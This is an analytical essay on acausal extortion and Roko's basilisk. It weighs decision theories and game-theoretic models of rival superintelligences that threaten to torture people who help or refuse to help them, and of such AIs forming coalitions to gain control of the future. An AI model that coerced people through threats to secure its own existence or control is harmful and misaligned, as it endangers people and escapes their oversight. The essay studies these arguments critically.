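One of Schwarz's commenters replied that a refuser could never receive a letter from a blackmailer who was always right, so there was no point asking what she should do with it. That may be a good answer for a perfect predictor, but Schwarz had allowed for mistakes. Another commenter pointed out that a functional agent would pay the dollar if the blackmailer made mistakes often enough. Schwarz agreed, but replied that the agent would still refuse if the blackmailer were accurate enough. Both are right. If ruin would cost $1,000,000, a functional agent would refuse only if the blackmailer made fewer than about one mistake in a million. No human blackmailer is likely to be that accurate, but if one were,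 and she made a rare mistake about you, you would lose $1,000,000 by refusing to pay $1.

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) makes the same kind of objection with a more extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in the left box, and you will burn to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there only because she predicted that you would take the right box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

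MacAskill argues that functional decision theory recommends taking the left box and burning to death. If your decision procedure recommended the left box, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, saving you $100. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his name for the basic principle that you should take the best option when you know exactly what each one will give you. A letter from the mechanical blackmailer puts you in the same position, because you know that paying will cost you $1,000 and refusing will cost $1,000,000.

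Abram Demski replied in the comments on MacAskill's post that you should judge a policy by how well you would expect it to do before you knew whether you would be unlucky. Someone who would take the left box has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of finding a bomb in it. He argued that criticising her policy because of the case where she does find one is like criticising a very good bet because it happened to lose.

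The comparison is only partly convincing. A gambler who has lost can't get the money back, but someone holding the blackmailer's letter can still save $999,000 by paying. That is why Schwarz and MacAskill think the letter should change her mind. Demski thinks that her willingness to pay would have given the blackmailer a reason to write to her.

MacAskill had another objection to judging choices by what you believed beforehand. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you preferred hummus. Choosing by your old beliefs would apparently mean ordering avocado. Demski answered that policies can take new information into account, so even by your old beliefs, the best policy was to order whichever you turned out to prefer. Choosing by policy gives a different answer from ordinary choice when somebody has predicted how you would respond to the information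 and that prediction affects whether you receive it.

### Could you be the blackmailer's simulation?

Some defenders of refusal argue that if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them, the person reading the letter might be the simulation. By refusing, she would stop the blackmailer from ever sending the letter to the real person. One of Schwarz's readers quoted him a comment that made much the same point, that whether the person reading the letter is real or merely hypothetical depends on whether she pays. Schwarz replied that he was certain he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

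Even someone unsure whether she is a simulation might have a reason to pay. A commenter on MacAskill's post considered a person who cares only about herself, and not about other copies of her. She could reason that if she is a simulation, the simulation will end as soon as she decides, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking the left box will kill her, so she should take the right one. The same reasoning would lead her to pay a blackmailer. The commenter thought this was a problem for applying updateless decision theory to humans, who may well be selfish in this way, but not for designing AIs, which need not be.

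Another commenter replied that even this selfish person would want to commit to choosing the left box before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed but pointed out that she hadn't done so. This returned them to the disagreement over whether someone should act as she would have committed to act.

### Other ways to become someone who refuses

You might reject functional decision theory and still accept that it is better to be someone who refuses to pay. MacAskill suggests using causal decision theory to evaluate characters and rules as well as individual acts. Paying a blackmailer could then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who wouldn't pay. He doesn't think this is contradictory, because the act and the disposition are different things.

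Schwarz instead suggests changing what the agent cares about. Someone proud enough would rather ruin the blackmailer than give in to her, so he can follow causal decision theory and still refuse. In mechanical blackmail, he would have to value ruining her at more than $999,000. A blackmailer who could see this would leave him alone, as she would Fiona. One of Schwarz's commenters objected that this gives up the distinction between an agent's goals and its strategy for achieving them. That objection seems fair if the aim is to say what an agent should do given its existing goals, but it matters less if the aim is to design an agent that blackmailers avoid.

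These alternatives also depend on timing. If an AI system had been proud from the beginning, the researcher in the retro blackmail case would see that pride in its original code and leave the system alone. Pride added later would come too late, unless he could predict the addition from the original code. MacAskill and Schwarz advise a causal agent to pay if it has no such pride and has not bound itself in time.

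Functional decision theory doesn't always help much either. MacAskill points out that a predictor can forecast your choice without simulating your reasoning. She might know only that Scottish people tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and English people tend to take both. A blackmailer might likewise send her letter to everyone in a group that usually pays. If you belong to the group, you will receive it whatever you would do, so a follower of functional decision theory would pay as readily as a follower of causal decision theory. Demski suggested that your choice might sometimes be partly linked to the group's. For example, a tenth of Scots might choose as they do because of a story they heard as children, which you heard too. But he thought this link could easily be too weak to change the prediction.

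### When there is no letter

Schwarz's and MacAskill's objections are harder to apply to the target of an acausal threat, because she never receives a letter. She doesn't know that anyone has threatened her, and she isn't certain what will happen if she refuses. She is more like Carl before the letter arrives, when he would still pay for a way to bind himself to refuse.

She might still treat the threat as if it had already been made. Suppose, for illustration, that she would lose 1 unit by complying and 1,000 if punished, and that she thinks there is a 1% chance that a future AI will punish people who refused. If she holds the 1% fixed, she loses 10 units on average by refusing and only 1 by complying, so she complies.

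A functional reasoner would ask whether the chance would still be 1% if she were someone who refused. If the AI won't adopt a policy of punishing her unless it predicts that she would comply, refusing should make punishment less likely. Refusing is the better policy if it would bring the chance below 0.1%. It might not lower the chance that far if the AI predicts her badly, or if the AI chooses a single policy for everyone and most other people comply. Refusing might also make no difference if the AI has already committed to punishing refusers whatever it predicts, as the Baron is in a position to do with the Countess.

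She would find it hard to estimate any of these chances. But she can refuse without knowing what the AI wants, which is one practical advantage over complying.

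## What if giving in to one threatener takes control from another?

A target who decides to comply has to choose which AI to help, and helping one may keep another from gaining control. The second AI could then have its own reason to threaten her.

A rival is any entity that loses control over the future when the target complies with the first threatener. If a rival has as much reason to threaten the target as the first threatener does, the first threat seems to lose its force. This argument has no settled name, but it could be called "the replacement objection."

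### An exchange between Horosphere and Interstice

Two LessWrong users, Horosphere and Interstice, worked through the objection after Horosphere asked for one clear reason not to worry about acausal extortion. Their discussion took place after Raemon published *Worrying less about acausal extortion* in May 2023, since Horosphere refers to that post. A few months after the discussion, in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, Horosphere credited Interstice with the argument about competing AIs.

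Interstice imagined two AIs, A and B, that hate each other and both want to exist. A would torture people who hadn't helped create it, and B would torture people who had helped create A. Horosphere agreed that other AIs would have an incentive to behave like B, but thought that an AI that punishes people for not helping it was more likely than one that punishes them for giving in to another AI.

Later, Horosphere suggested that future superintelligences would at least want people to bring them into existence. Interstice asked which ones, since there are many possible superintelligences and "[m]aking one more likely makes another less likely." Interstice added that if there were only one, it would have no reason to extort anybody.

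Horosphere replied that a superintelligence might not see a very similar one as a competitor. A person who loses one brain cell in a head injury still thinks of herself as the same person. Similarly, a slightly altered superintelligence would probably think of itself as almost the same being as before.

Interstice answered that if people can only alter the superintelligence slightly, it has no reason to threaten them either. Horosphere thought it might still have a reason, because it would probably care about tiny differences in its chance of controlling a whole universe, or its light cone (the part of space and time it could ever affect). Interstice replied that in that case, "whatever other entity is counterfactually getting more eventual control" would care too, meaning the AI that would have had more control if the person had chosen differently. Interstice then said they were going in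 circles.

Part of the trouble is that a small change to what an AI is like is very different from a small change to the chance that it exists. Someone might have only a one in a trillion chance of affecting whether the future belongs to an AI that loves humans or one that loves paperclips, but the two futures would have almost nothing in common.

Suppose, for illustration, that controlling the future is worth 10²⁰ units to A, a future run by B is worth nothing to A, and one person's help raises A's chance of control by one in a trillion. Her help is then worth 100 million units to A on average, which could easily make it worth punishing her if she refused. But if B values control as highly and its chance falls by the same one in a trillion, B loses 100 million units on average when she helps A. Now suppose the two AIs are so alike that each values a future run by the other only a billionth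 less than a future it runs itself. Her help then gains A only a tenth of a unit on average, and B loses the same amount.

Interstice argued that A has almost nothing to gain by threatening anyone if the two AIs are nearly the same, and that B has about as much to lose as A has to gain if they are very different. Horosphere accepted that B would care if it really were a separate entity, but expected AIs without human values to cooperate with one another.

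### The objection step by step

With A as the threatener and B as its rival, the argument runs as follows:

1. A threatens the target because her help would raise its chance of controlling the future.
2. Whatever chance of control A gains from her help, B loses.
3. B minds losing that chance as much as A would like to gain it.
4. B can predict her and punish her as well as A can, and she can reason about B as well as she can about A.
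5. So B has as much reason to punish her for complying as A has to punish her for refusing.
6. If both act on those reasons, she can expect as much harm from B if she complies as from A if she refuses.
7. Complying also costs her something, so she does better by refusing.
8. A can work this out, so it has nothing to gain by threatening her.

The first four steps are assumptions, and the fifth follows from them. The sixth adds another assumption, because B might have a reason to threaten her and still not do it.

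Step 1 may look odd, since an AI that can punish people already exists and no longer needs their help to exist. Horosphere argues in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* that the AI would care about the number and proportion of possible worlds in which it exists. A policy of punishing refusal might influence people in every world where someone considers the same argument, including worlds where the AI might otherwise never exist. An AI that cared only about existing in its own world would already have what it wanted.

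Thinking in terms of proportions seems to support step 2, because if A exists in a larger proportion of possible worlds, it must be absent from a smaller proportion. But the objection also requires a rival that loses what A gains.

### When A gains and no rival AI loses

Step 2 assumes that the total amount of control is fixed, so A can gain control only by taking it from B. This holds if someone is certain to build either A or B, and the target can affect only which one. It can fail if there might never be a superintelligence.

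Suppose that if the target refuses, there is a 10% chance that A will control the future, a 10% chance that B will, and an 80% chance that nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Her help would raise A's chance to 11%. The extra percentage point could come entirely from the 80% chance that nobody builds one, which would leave B's chance at 10%.

| Where A's extra point comes from | A controls the future | B controls the future | No superintelligence |
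|---|---|---|---|
| All from B | 11% | 9% | 80% |
| All from futures with no superintelligence | 11% | 10% | 79% |
| From both, in proportion to their chances | 11% | 9.89% | 79.11% |

In the first row, B loses as much as A gains, as the objection requires. In the second, B loses nothing, so it has no reason to care what she does. In the third, B loses about a ninth of what A gains, so its reason to threaten her is much weaker than A's.

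In the second row, help brings about something that would otherwise never happen. The people who would have run a future without a superintelligence do lose control, so they count as rivals. They might threaten to punish anyone who helped to build A. But they would be far worse than a superintelligence at predicting what she would do, and they probably couldn't hurt her as much. Step 4 would then be false even though these people had lost the control that A gained.

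Interstice remarks that a superintelligence would have no reason to extort people if it were the only possible one, but this also overlooks the possibility that nobody builds one. Even if A were the only superintelligence anyone could ever build, it might still want help, because otherwise nobody might build it.

Whether helping A creates a powerful rival can also depend on timing. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes Roko's original AI as wanting people to create it both earlier and in more worlds. Suppose that A would take control in 2060 without the target's help and in 2050 with it. A gains ten years, and the only losers are whoever would have been in charge during those years. But if B would otherwise have taken control in 2055, the target's help lets A take control first and gain all the control that B would have had, which makes B a powerful rival.

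The kind of help she gives also matters. Horosphere's post argues that a rational person who had already thought deeply about the basilisk would choose to speed up AI progress. That wouldn't favour A in particular. If it raised both A's chance and B's from 10% to 11%, B would gain as much as A and would have no reason to punish her. The people who would otherwise have stayed in control would lose, and so would any AI that only a slower, more careful project would have built, so that AI might be a real rival even though B is not.

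The objection is therefore more convincing when the target is choosing between AIs than when she is choosing whether there will be one.

### Three ways to replace a threatener

Agents other than a rival with the opposite demand might also take a threatener's place. Suppose again that Alice will destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000.

Carol is bidding against Alice for a house and doesn't want her to have the extra money, so she tells Bob that she will destroy his $10,000 if he pays Alice. Because a rival has now made the opposite demand, paying Alice no longer makes Bob safe.

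Now suppose there is no Carol. Bob refuses and Alice gives up, but her brother takes over the button as her successor and asks for the same $1,000. He gives Bob no reason to think that paying is dangerous, but Bob has gained less than he hoped by refusing Alice. Paying may not get rid of successors either, because giving in encourages other people to extort you, as Baumann points out in *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

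Alice could also take a pill that makes her enjoy ruining people who refuse to pay her. Bob would still face only one demand, but he couldn't count on Alice to back down to save the $500 it costs to press the button.

Only Carol punishes Bob for paying, so only her threat supports the replacement objection. If Alice's brother and the pill change anything, they make refusing less attractive.

Interstice compared giving in to acausal threats with paying danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders. The comparison was about rivals. Interstice argued that giving in to the agents keenest on extortion encourages other agents to start "counter-extorting" you. This is easy to mix up with the usual lesson of danegeld, that the raiders come back for more, which would make them successors with the same demand.

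### How dangerous does the rival have to be?

The objection assumes that A and B are equally dangerous to the target. If they aren't, she has to compare what she can expect to lose by refusing with what she can expect to lose by complying. She should comply if

p_A × f_A × h_A > c + p_B × f_B × h_B

where:

- p_A is the chance that A gains control if she refuses, and p_B is the chance that B gains control if she complies.
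- f_A is the chance that A, once in control, follows through by punishing her for refusing. f_B is the chance that B punishes her for complying.
- h_A and h_B are the harms they would inflict.
- c is what complying costs her.

The left side is her average loss from refusing, and the right side is her average loss from complying. The comparison assumes that A never punishes people who comply and B never punishes people who refuse. It also assumes the chances of follow-through are fixed, so it leaves out any protection she might get by being known to refuse.

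Suppose A has a 10% chance of gaining control, and each AI, once in control, has a 50% chance of following through on its threat. The person they threaten would lose 1,000 units from either punishment and 10 from complying. If she refuses, she loses 0.10 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 units on average. Her total loss from complying depends on B's chance of gaining control.

| B's chance of control | Average loss from refusing | Average loss from complying | Better choice | Most that A could demand |
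|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no rival) | 50 | 10 | Comply | 50 |
| 5% | 50 | 35 | Comply | 25 |
| 8% | 50 | 50 | Either | 10 |
| 10% (equal rival) | 50 | 60 | Refuse | 0 |

She complies if A has no rival and refuses if B is as likely as A to gain control, as the objection implies. But she still complies if B is only half as likely. The two choices are equally good when B's chance is 8%, which is four fifths of A's, so she has a reason to comply only if B's chance is lower than that.

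The last column gives the largest cost the target would accept to satisfy A. Without a rival, A could demand up to 50 units. A rival with a 5% chance of control halves that limit, and an equal rival reduces it to zero. A rival therefore weakens A's threat by degrees. If A demands only 10 units, the rival defeats the threat only when it is nearly as dangerous as A, but if complying would cost 45 units, the target should refuse whenever B's chance of control is above 1%.

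The product of chance of control, chance of follow-through and harm has to be nearly equal for A and the rival. A rival that is half as likely to gain control but certain to follow through is as dangerous as A in this example, because 0.05 × 1 × 1,000 is also 50. But a rival with the same 10% chance of control would not defeat A's threat if its chance of following through were below 40%.

Horosphere's doubt about B matters because if an AI is less likely to punish people for obeying a threat than for ignoring one, f_B is lower than f_A, and B's threat might be too weak to cancel A's even if B is just as likely to gain control. Interstice thought that many other AIs would have the same incentive as B, which would make complying more dangerous. Neither gave any figures, but with the ones used here, a fall in f_B from 50% to 40% is enough to change the answer.

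### Why a worse punishment needs a closer match

If A and B are equally likely to follow through and would punish equally severely, the two choices are equally good when A's chance of control exceeds B's by c / (f × h). In the example, that is 10 / 500, or two percentage points. This gap shrinks as the punishment gets worse.

| Harm from either punishment | B's chance of control at which the choices are equal |
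|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 9.98% |
| 10,000,000 | 9.9998% |

This makes it harder to reassure people about the basilisk with the replacement objection, because people who fear the basilisk usually imagine a terrible punishment. Horosphere wrote that if torture is painful enough, nothing matters more to the person suffering it than avoiding it. If the harm is ten million units, a rival with a 9.99% chance of control wouldn't defeat a threat from an AI with a 10% chance. She would lose 10 units by complying, but her average loss from punishment would fall by 500.

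But this doesn't give her a good reason to comply either. If B's chance were 10.01% instead, complying would add 500 units to her average loss from punishment, besides the 10 units she gives up by complying. The harms are so large that those 10 units hardly matter, and her decision depends almost entirely on which AI is more dangerous. Both chances are very uncertain, and she would need to know them to within about 0.0002 percentage points to be sure that they cancelled out. She would also need to know them extremely well to be sure that they didn't, unless she had some other reason to think that one AI was clearly more dangerous.

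### What if her choice affects who can punish her?

An ordinary donor could barely change either AI's chance of gaining control. Someone with more influence, such as the head of a large AI company, would have to consider how her own choice changes those chances.

Suppose A and B would each have a 10% chance of control if she refused, but her help would move three percentage points from B to A. Refusing still loses her 50 units on average. If she complies, B's chance of control falls to 7%, so she loses 10 + 35 = 45 units on average. She should comply even though the two AIs start out equally matched, because helping A makes B less likely to gain control and punish her. If her help moved only two points, the two choices would be equally good, and if it moved fewer, she should refuse.

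More influence can also weaken a threat against her. Suppose there is no rival, and her help would raise A's chance of gaining control from 1% to 10%. If she refuses, A has only a 1% chance of being able to punish her. Refusing therefore loses her 5 units on average, while complying loses her 10, so she should refuse. If A could never gain control without her, it could not punish her for refusing.

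An AI can therefore only threaten people whose help it doesn't need. Roko's AI meets this condition because many people might contribute to it, so it could exist even if any one of them refused. But the less it depends on a particular donor, the less it gains by influencing her, so Horosphere has to say that the AI would care about very small differences in its chance of control.

### A rival that punishes people for doing nothing

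The calculations so far assume that B would leave her alone if she didn't help A. Another user in the same discussion asked why Horosphere wasn't equally afraid of a more demanding B, one that would torture people for not having tried to prevent A from existing.

With that kind of rival, doing nothing no longer keeps you safe from B. Suppose the two AIs are equally dangerous, the figures are the same as before, and working against A requires as much sacrifice as helping it.

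| Choice | Cost of acting | Average loss from A's punishment | Average loss from B's punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help A | 10 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Work against A | 10 | 50 | 0 | 60 |

If she believes both threats, doing nothing is the worst of her three options. She has no reason to prefer helping A to helping B, so A may gain nothing overall if as many people work against it as help it. But the rival has given her a reason to help one of them, whereas the replacement objection seemed to show that she could safely ignore both.

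Ignoring both threateners, A and B, is still best if B is unlikely to punish people who did nothing. If B, once in control, would never punish people who worked against A and would have a 50% chance of punishing those who helped A, doing nothing is the best choice as long as B's chance of punishing people who did nothing is below 10%.

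## Would the displaced rival threaten back?

B may have as much reason as A to threaten the target and still decide not to. Preparing a counter-threat uses resources, and B would waste them if A never made the first threat. A gains nothing from a threat that B will cancel. Each has to predict the other before deciding.

A small game with invented figures illustrates the problem. A and B each decide whether to threaten the target, without knowing what the other has decided. She helps A only if A threatens her and B doesn't. The payoffs depend on three numbers:

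- G is the value of the control that her help would move from B to A. Here it is 1,000.
- k is what A spends on punishing her if she refuses. Here it is 100.
- m is what B spends on keeping a counter-threat ready, whether or not A threatens her. Here it is 10.

| | B makes no counter-threat | B makes a counter-threat |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: −10 |
| A threatens | A: +1,000, B: −1,000 | A: −100, B: −10 |

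In the bottom right cell, she refuses to help A because B would punish her for it, so A has to spend 100 on punishing her. B never has to punish anyone, because she never helps A while B is threatening her. The game assumes that both AIs would carry out their threats.

Whatever the two AIs choose, one of them could have done better by choosing differently:

- If B makes no counter-threat, A gains 1,000 by threatening.
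- If A threatens, B would rather spend 10 than lose 1,000.
- If B makes a counter-threat, A would rather leave the target alone than lose 100.
- If A leaves her alone, B can save 10 by dropping the counter-threat, and then A can gain 1,000 by threatening again.

The game is stable only if each AI acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its strategy. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Suppose B makes a counter-threat with probability q. A gets nothing if it leaves the target alone and an average of (1 − q)G − qk if it threatens her. These are equal when q = G/(G + k), which is 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91. Suppose A threatens with probability p. B loses an average of pG without a counter-threat and m with one. These are equal when p = m/G, or 0.01.

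So B threatens the target 91% of the time, and A threatens her only 1% of the time. She helps A in about one game in 1,100. A punishes her in about one in 110, ten times as often, because when A threatens her, B is usually threatening her too. The rival makes A's threat almost useless but leaves the target with a small risk of being punished.

The 1% could be the share of AIs in A's position that would make the threat, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to decide at random.

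Each AI's probability depends on the other's payoffs. If m doubled to 20, B would still make a counter-threat 91% of the time, but A would threaten 2% of the time instead of 1%. If A lost only 10 by punishing the target, B would have to be ready 99% of the time to deter A.

If B gives up nothing by making a counter-threat, B can always have one ready, and A never threatens. The replacement objection depends on this result. It may be plausible, since an AI might become disposed to punish compliance without using many resources, as long as it rarely had to punish anyone.

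But some targets might help A even when B was threatening them, perhaps because they had never thought of B. If a fraction e of them would do so, A gains eG − (1 − e)k on average by threatening, even if B always threatens too. With these figures, A profits if more than one target in eleven would ignore B. Similarly, Horosphere told Interstice that few people have heard of a threat like B's, so few are likely to respond to it.

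### Why the argument goes in circles

The reasoning is circular, though it sounds like progress when put into words. A would threaten her because her help is worth so much. But then B would threaten her too, so A would gain nothing and would leave her alone. B then wouldn't need a counter-threat, so A could safely threaten her after all.

Every step is a correct response to the one before, and the last leads back to the first. The threat therefore seems to work if one stops after A's move and to fail if one stops after B's. Horosphere and Interstice could each be right about one step without settling whether the threat works.

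The circle depends on letting each AI in turn change its mind while the other's choice stays fixed. It ends, and A's threat fails, if either AI can find out what the other is going to do. If B can tell whether A will threaten before B has to spend anything, B would spend the 10 whenever A threatened, so A wouldn't threaten and B would keep the 10. If A can see B's choice instead, B spends the 10 and A leaves the target alone.

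A therefore needs B to be bad at predicting A. But the target has to predict A too, or A's threat can't influence her. It would be strange if a human could predict A and a rival superintelligence couldn't.

The game also assumes that the target knows which AIs are threatening her. If she can only guess, there is a stable outcome in which she refuses, A makes no threat, and B makes no counter-threat. A can't do better by threatening her, because she wouldn't know about the threat and would still refuse, and A would have to spend 100 on punishing her. B can't do better either. The cycle would start again only if her beliefs about what A would do depended on what A would really do.

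### What if many rivals share the loss?

So far, one rival has lost everything that A gained. Suppose instead that 200 rivals would lose 5 units each. Together they would still lose 1,000, but none of them would spend 10 on a counter-threat to save 5, so A's threat succeeds.

They could solve this by combining. One counter-threat would protect all 200, so as few as three of them could make it together and still come out ahead, each giving up about 3.3 units to save 5. But each would rather be one of the 197 who contribute nothing.

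Each rival may leave it to the others to act, even when each has enough at stake to act alone. Suppose there are 50 rivals who would lose 20 each. A rival that knew nobody else would act would spend 10 to do so. If there is a 50% chance that one of the other 49 will act, it is indifferent between acting and not acting. If A is certain to threaten, and all 50 rivals are indifferent in this way, decide independently and are equally likely to act, there is a 49% chance that none of them does.

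The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other numbers of rivals, with the total loss kept at 1,000. For N rivals, with N from 2 to 100, the chance that none of them acts is (mN/G) raised to the power N/(N − 1).

| Rivals | Loss to each | Chance that none makes a counter-threat | A's average result from threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | −100 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.4% | −74 |
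| 12 | 83.3 | 9.9% | +9 |
| 50 | 20 | 49% | +442 |
| 200 | 5 | 100% | +1,000 |

With these figures, A can profit by always threatening once there are 12 or more rivals, even though each of the 12 would lose more than eight times what it would spend on a counter-threat. Better coordination would change this. If everyone expected one particular rival to make the counter-threat, because it had the most to lose or would spend the least, that rival might do so and A would give up.

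*Factors of extortion scenarios* finds the same difficulty with efforts to prevent extortion in general. Most agents would benefit if threats became harder to make, because threats destroy more value than threateners gain. But an agent can leave the work to others, and those most vulnerable to extortion have the most reason to contribute. Baumann suggests potential targets could form coalitions to punish threateners. A's rivals might do something similar, but if they can't communicate, each has to predict that enough of the others will join in.

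### Rewards instead of punishments

Economists have studied a less sinister version of this contest, in which several parties offer one person money to influence her decision. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) presents a model in which each bidder names a sum for every decision she could make. She chooses the decision that brings her the most after subtracting any cost to herself, and the bidders pay what they offered for that decision.

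Suppose A would pay up to 900 for the target's help, and 200 rivals would each pay up to 5 to prevent it. If each rival offers 4.50 for a refusal, together they match A's 900, and the target can refuse. No rival gains by offering less, because A would then win and that rival would lose 5.

Bernheim and Whinston show that the bidders need not free ride, even though they resemble a group of people paying for a public good. They focus on what they call truthful equilibria, in which the differences between a bidder's offers match the differences in what the outcomes are worth to it, except that no offer can fall below zero. In these equilibria, the decision-maker always picks the option with the greatest total value. The equilibria are also stable if groups of bidders can talk to each other and change their offers together.

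The 200 rivals do better here than they did with counter-threats because each can add a small amount and give it up only if the combined effort works. To keep a counter-threat ready, a rival must give up 10 from the start, and a partial counter-threat may be useless.

Even with payments, some small rivals may free ride on others. *Reform for Sale* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2023) models lobbying where the policymaker must also put in effort to get a reform through. Competition among lobbyists can lead to an efficient result, but only if the policymaker pays groups that the reform hurts. If payments can only go to the policymaker, groups that want the same thing free ride on one another, and only some of them stay active. The case with one-way payments may be the closer comparison, because an AI that doesn't exist yet can't collect money from its target.

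Competition also affects the target very differently depending on whether the AIs use rewards or threats. Bernheim and Whinston found that the decision-maker earns more when the bidders disagree more strongly. If control is worth 1,000 to A and 1,000 to B, each will offer up to 1,000, and the decision-maker collects 1,000 whichever she chooses, which leaves the winner no better off than the loser.

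With threats, the same competition hurts her. Suppose she would receive 50 units of punishment on average whether she refused A or helped A. If both AIs double the punishment, she would receive 100 units either way, which leaves her twice as badly off and no more likely to help A.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers "threat auctions" of this kind, in which several extortionists try to outdo each other with ever larger threats against the same target. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some are more likely to carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively thinks such auctions wouldn't work very well. As the number of threats grows, the target would lose more by giving in, and so has more reason never to give in to anyone.

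*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models groups that use both bribes and threats of punishment to influence public officials. The threats make public office less rewarding, so able people have less reason to seek it. Some targets of acausal threats may have a similar choice. If influencing which AI gains control is dangerous, people may prefer not to be in a position to do so.

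The bidding model doesn't cover such threats directly. Bernheim and Whinston mention professors who use "threats or favors" to get a secretary to do their work first, and their model can include negative offers. But a negative offer is money the decision-maker pays to the bidder, so one gains what the other loses, whereas both A and the target lose when A punishes the target. Bernheim and Whinston's proof that the outcome is efficient therefore doesn't show that rival threateners would reach a sensible result.

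The outcome depends on the resources needed to influence someone as well as how much each side cares. If every unit A spent on rewards were worth two units to the target, A's wishes would count double. A would then win with a gain of 900 against rivals who stood to lose 1,000. An AI that can punish people using very few resources may have a similar advantage over a rival that cares just as much.

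### What if the rival has similar aims?

Horosphere doubted that a superintelligence would treat a slightly different version of itself as a rival. To include this in the game, suppose A and B share a fraction s of their aims, so that each values a future run by the other s times as much as a future it runs itself. Each then has only (1 − s)G at stake.

This does more than shrink the contest, because punishing the target and keeping a counter-threat ready still take at least as many resources as before.

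| Shared aims | What is at stake for each | How often A threatens | How often B makes a counter-threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 500 | 2% | 83% |
| 90% | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| 98% | 20 | 50% | 17% |
| 99.5% | 5 | 100% | 0% |

As the AIs become more alike, A threatens more often and B responds less. In the last row, B would lose only 5 units if A's threat succeeded, so it won't give up 10 to prevent it. Horosphere therefore has a point. A very similar rival might not threaten back, and A could still gain a little by threatening.

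That result depends on A using no resources on its threat unless the target refuses. If A also had to spend 10 to make its threat credible, it would lose 5 by threatening her in the last row, even if she complied, so neither AI would make a threat. Similarity helps A only if a threat takes fewer resources to prepare than a counter-threat, and similarity doesn't make that likely.

Horosphere had another reason to expect the rivals to be alike. The AIs that people might build on Earth would have only a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so their goals would probably be correlated. An AI that wanted to fill the universe with spherical planets made of water would be unlikely to face a rival that wanted exactly the opposite.

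But B doesn't have to want the opposite of what A wants. Suppose B wants to fill the universe with factories. It has nothing against water planets, but it needs the same matter to build with. They share no aims, so a future run by A is worth nothing to B, and the full 1,000 is at stake. If their aims were opposite, each would see a future run by the other as worse than nothing, and more than 1,000 would be at stake.

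Two AIs can also have very similar reasons for acting without sharing any aims. Horosphere suggested that AIs without human values would have similar instrumental goals, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into themselves. They would then want the same things, but each would want them for itself.

### Could the threateners join forces?

Horosphere's main reply was that rivals might cooperate. AIs that don't care about people could agree, without communicating, to threaten people jointly, and could outbid the few AIs that do care. Whatever their other goals, the indifferent AIs would all accept human suffering in exchange for existing in more worlds. Horosphere thought it might even make sense to treat them as one agent.

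If A and B acted as one agent, though, they would have no reason to make A's original threat. Moving 1,000 units of control from B to A gains them nothing as a whole, and they might have to spend 100 punishing the target. They would have to demand something that takes control from somebody outside the coalition. For example, they might threaten everyone who doesn't help build some AI that is indifferent to people, whichever one it turns out to be.

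Suppose that obeying this demand would move 1,000 units of control to the AI that ends up in charge, 600 of them from other members of its coalition. The coalition would gain only 400, and the members that lost the 600 would need a reason to stay. They might stay if each expected to gain overall from the many cases in which people obeyed the demand, but they would have to predict one another well enough to trust that arrangement.

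Interstice objected that these AIs have little in common except their indifference to people. They may differ from each other as much as they differ from an AI with human values, and we may group them together only because we know so little about them. Interstice also thought that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group, because if people partly succeed in giving AIs human values, many AIs will share those values, whereas failed attempts will produce AIs with a huge range of different values.

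The largest group can still be a minority. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI with human values gains control, and 70 other AIs each have a 1% chance. The AI with human values is thirty times as likely to gain control as any of the others, but it could be outweighed if all 70 worked together. Interstice's argument implies that such a coalition would be harder to form, since every member would prefer a demand that favoured itself, but it doesn't rule one out.

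We also can't assume that agents will cooperate whenever it would benefit all of them. Bernheim and Whinston describe two people bidding for an object that can be divided in two. The best division gives each person one part and is worth 12 in total. But there is also an equilibrium in which both bid only for the whole object and one of them gets it, which is worth only 8. Neither bids for a part because the other doesn't. A and B could get stuck in a similar way, each trying to control the whole future when both would do better by sharing it.

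Some AIs would never join such a coalition because they reject extortion or care about the people it would hurt. Their refusal makes the coalition smaller, but it may also weaken the replacement objection. An AI that cares about people is a rival, because it will lose control if the coalition's threat succeeds, but it is very unlikely to torture someone for giving in to a threat. If the only rivals left outside the coalition are like this, there may be nobody to make the counter-threat that the objection relies on.

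Instead, a caring AI could reward people for refusing. Suppose, as before, that the target loses 10 units if she complies and an average of 50 in punishment if she refuses. The reward would have to be worth more than 40 on average to change her mind. If the caring AI had a 10% chance of gaining control and was certain to keep its promise, the reward would have to be worth more than 400 to her.

The drawback is that the AI would have to reward everyone who refused, whereas a threat takes very few resources if everyone gives in to it. An AI that cares about people might be glad to make them better off anyway, but it would have to treat refusers better than it otherwise would have, or the reward would give them no reason to refuse.

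### Norms against extortion

Critch's *Acausal normalcy* argues that shared norms matter more than one-to-one deals, which is another reason to doubt that a coalition of threateners would get its way. It adds that civilizations could refuse trades they wanted to discourage.

Critch thinks respect for boundaries is a good candidate for such a norm. His examples include a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side before crossing it. He suggests that distant civilizations should somehow get our consent before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves or their ideas. He also suggests that someone who can influence your beliefs should give you true and helpful ones. Torturing people to influence their choices would presumably break norms like these.

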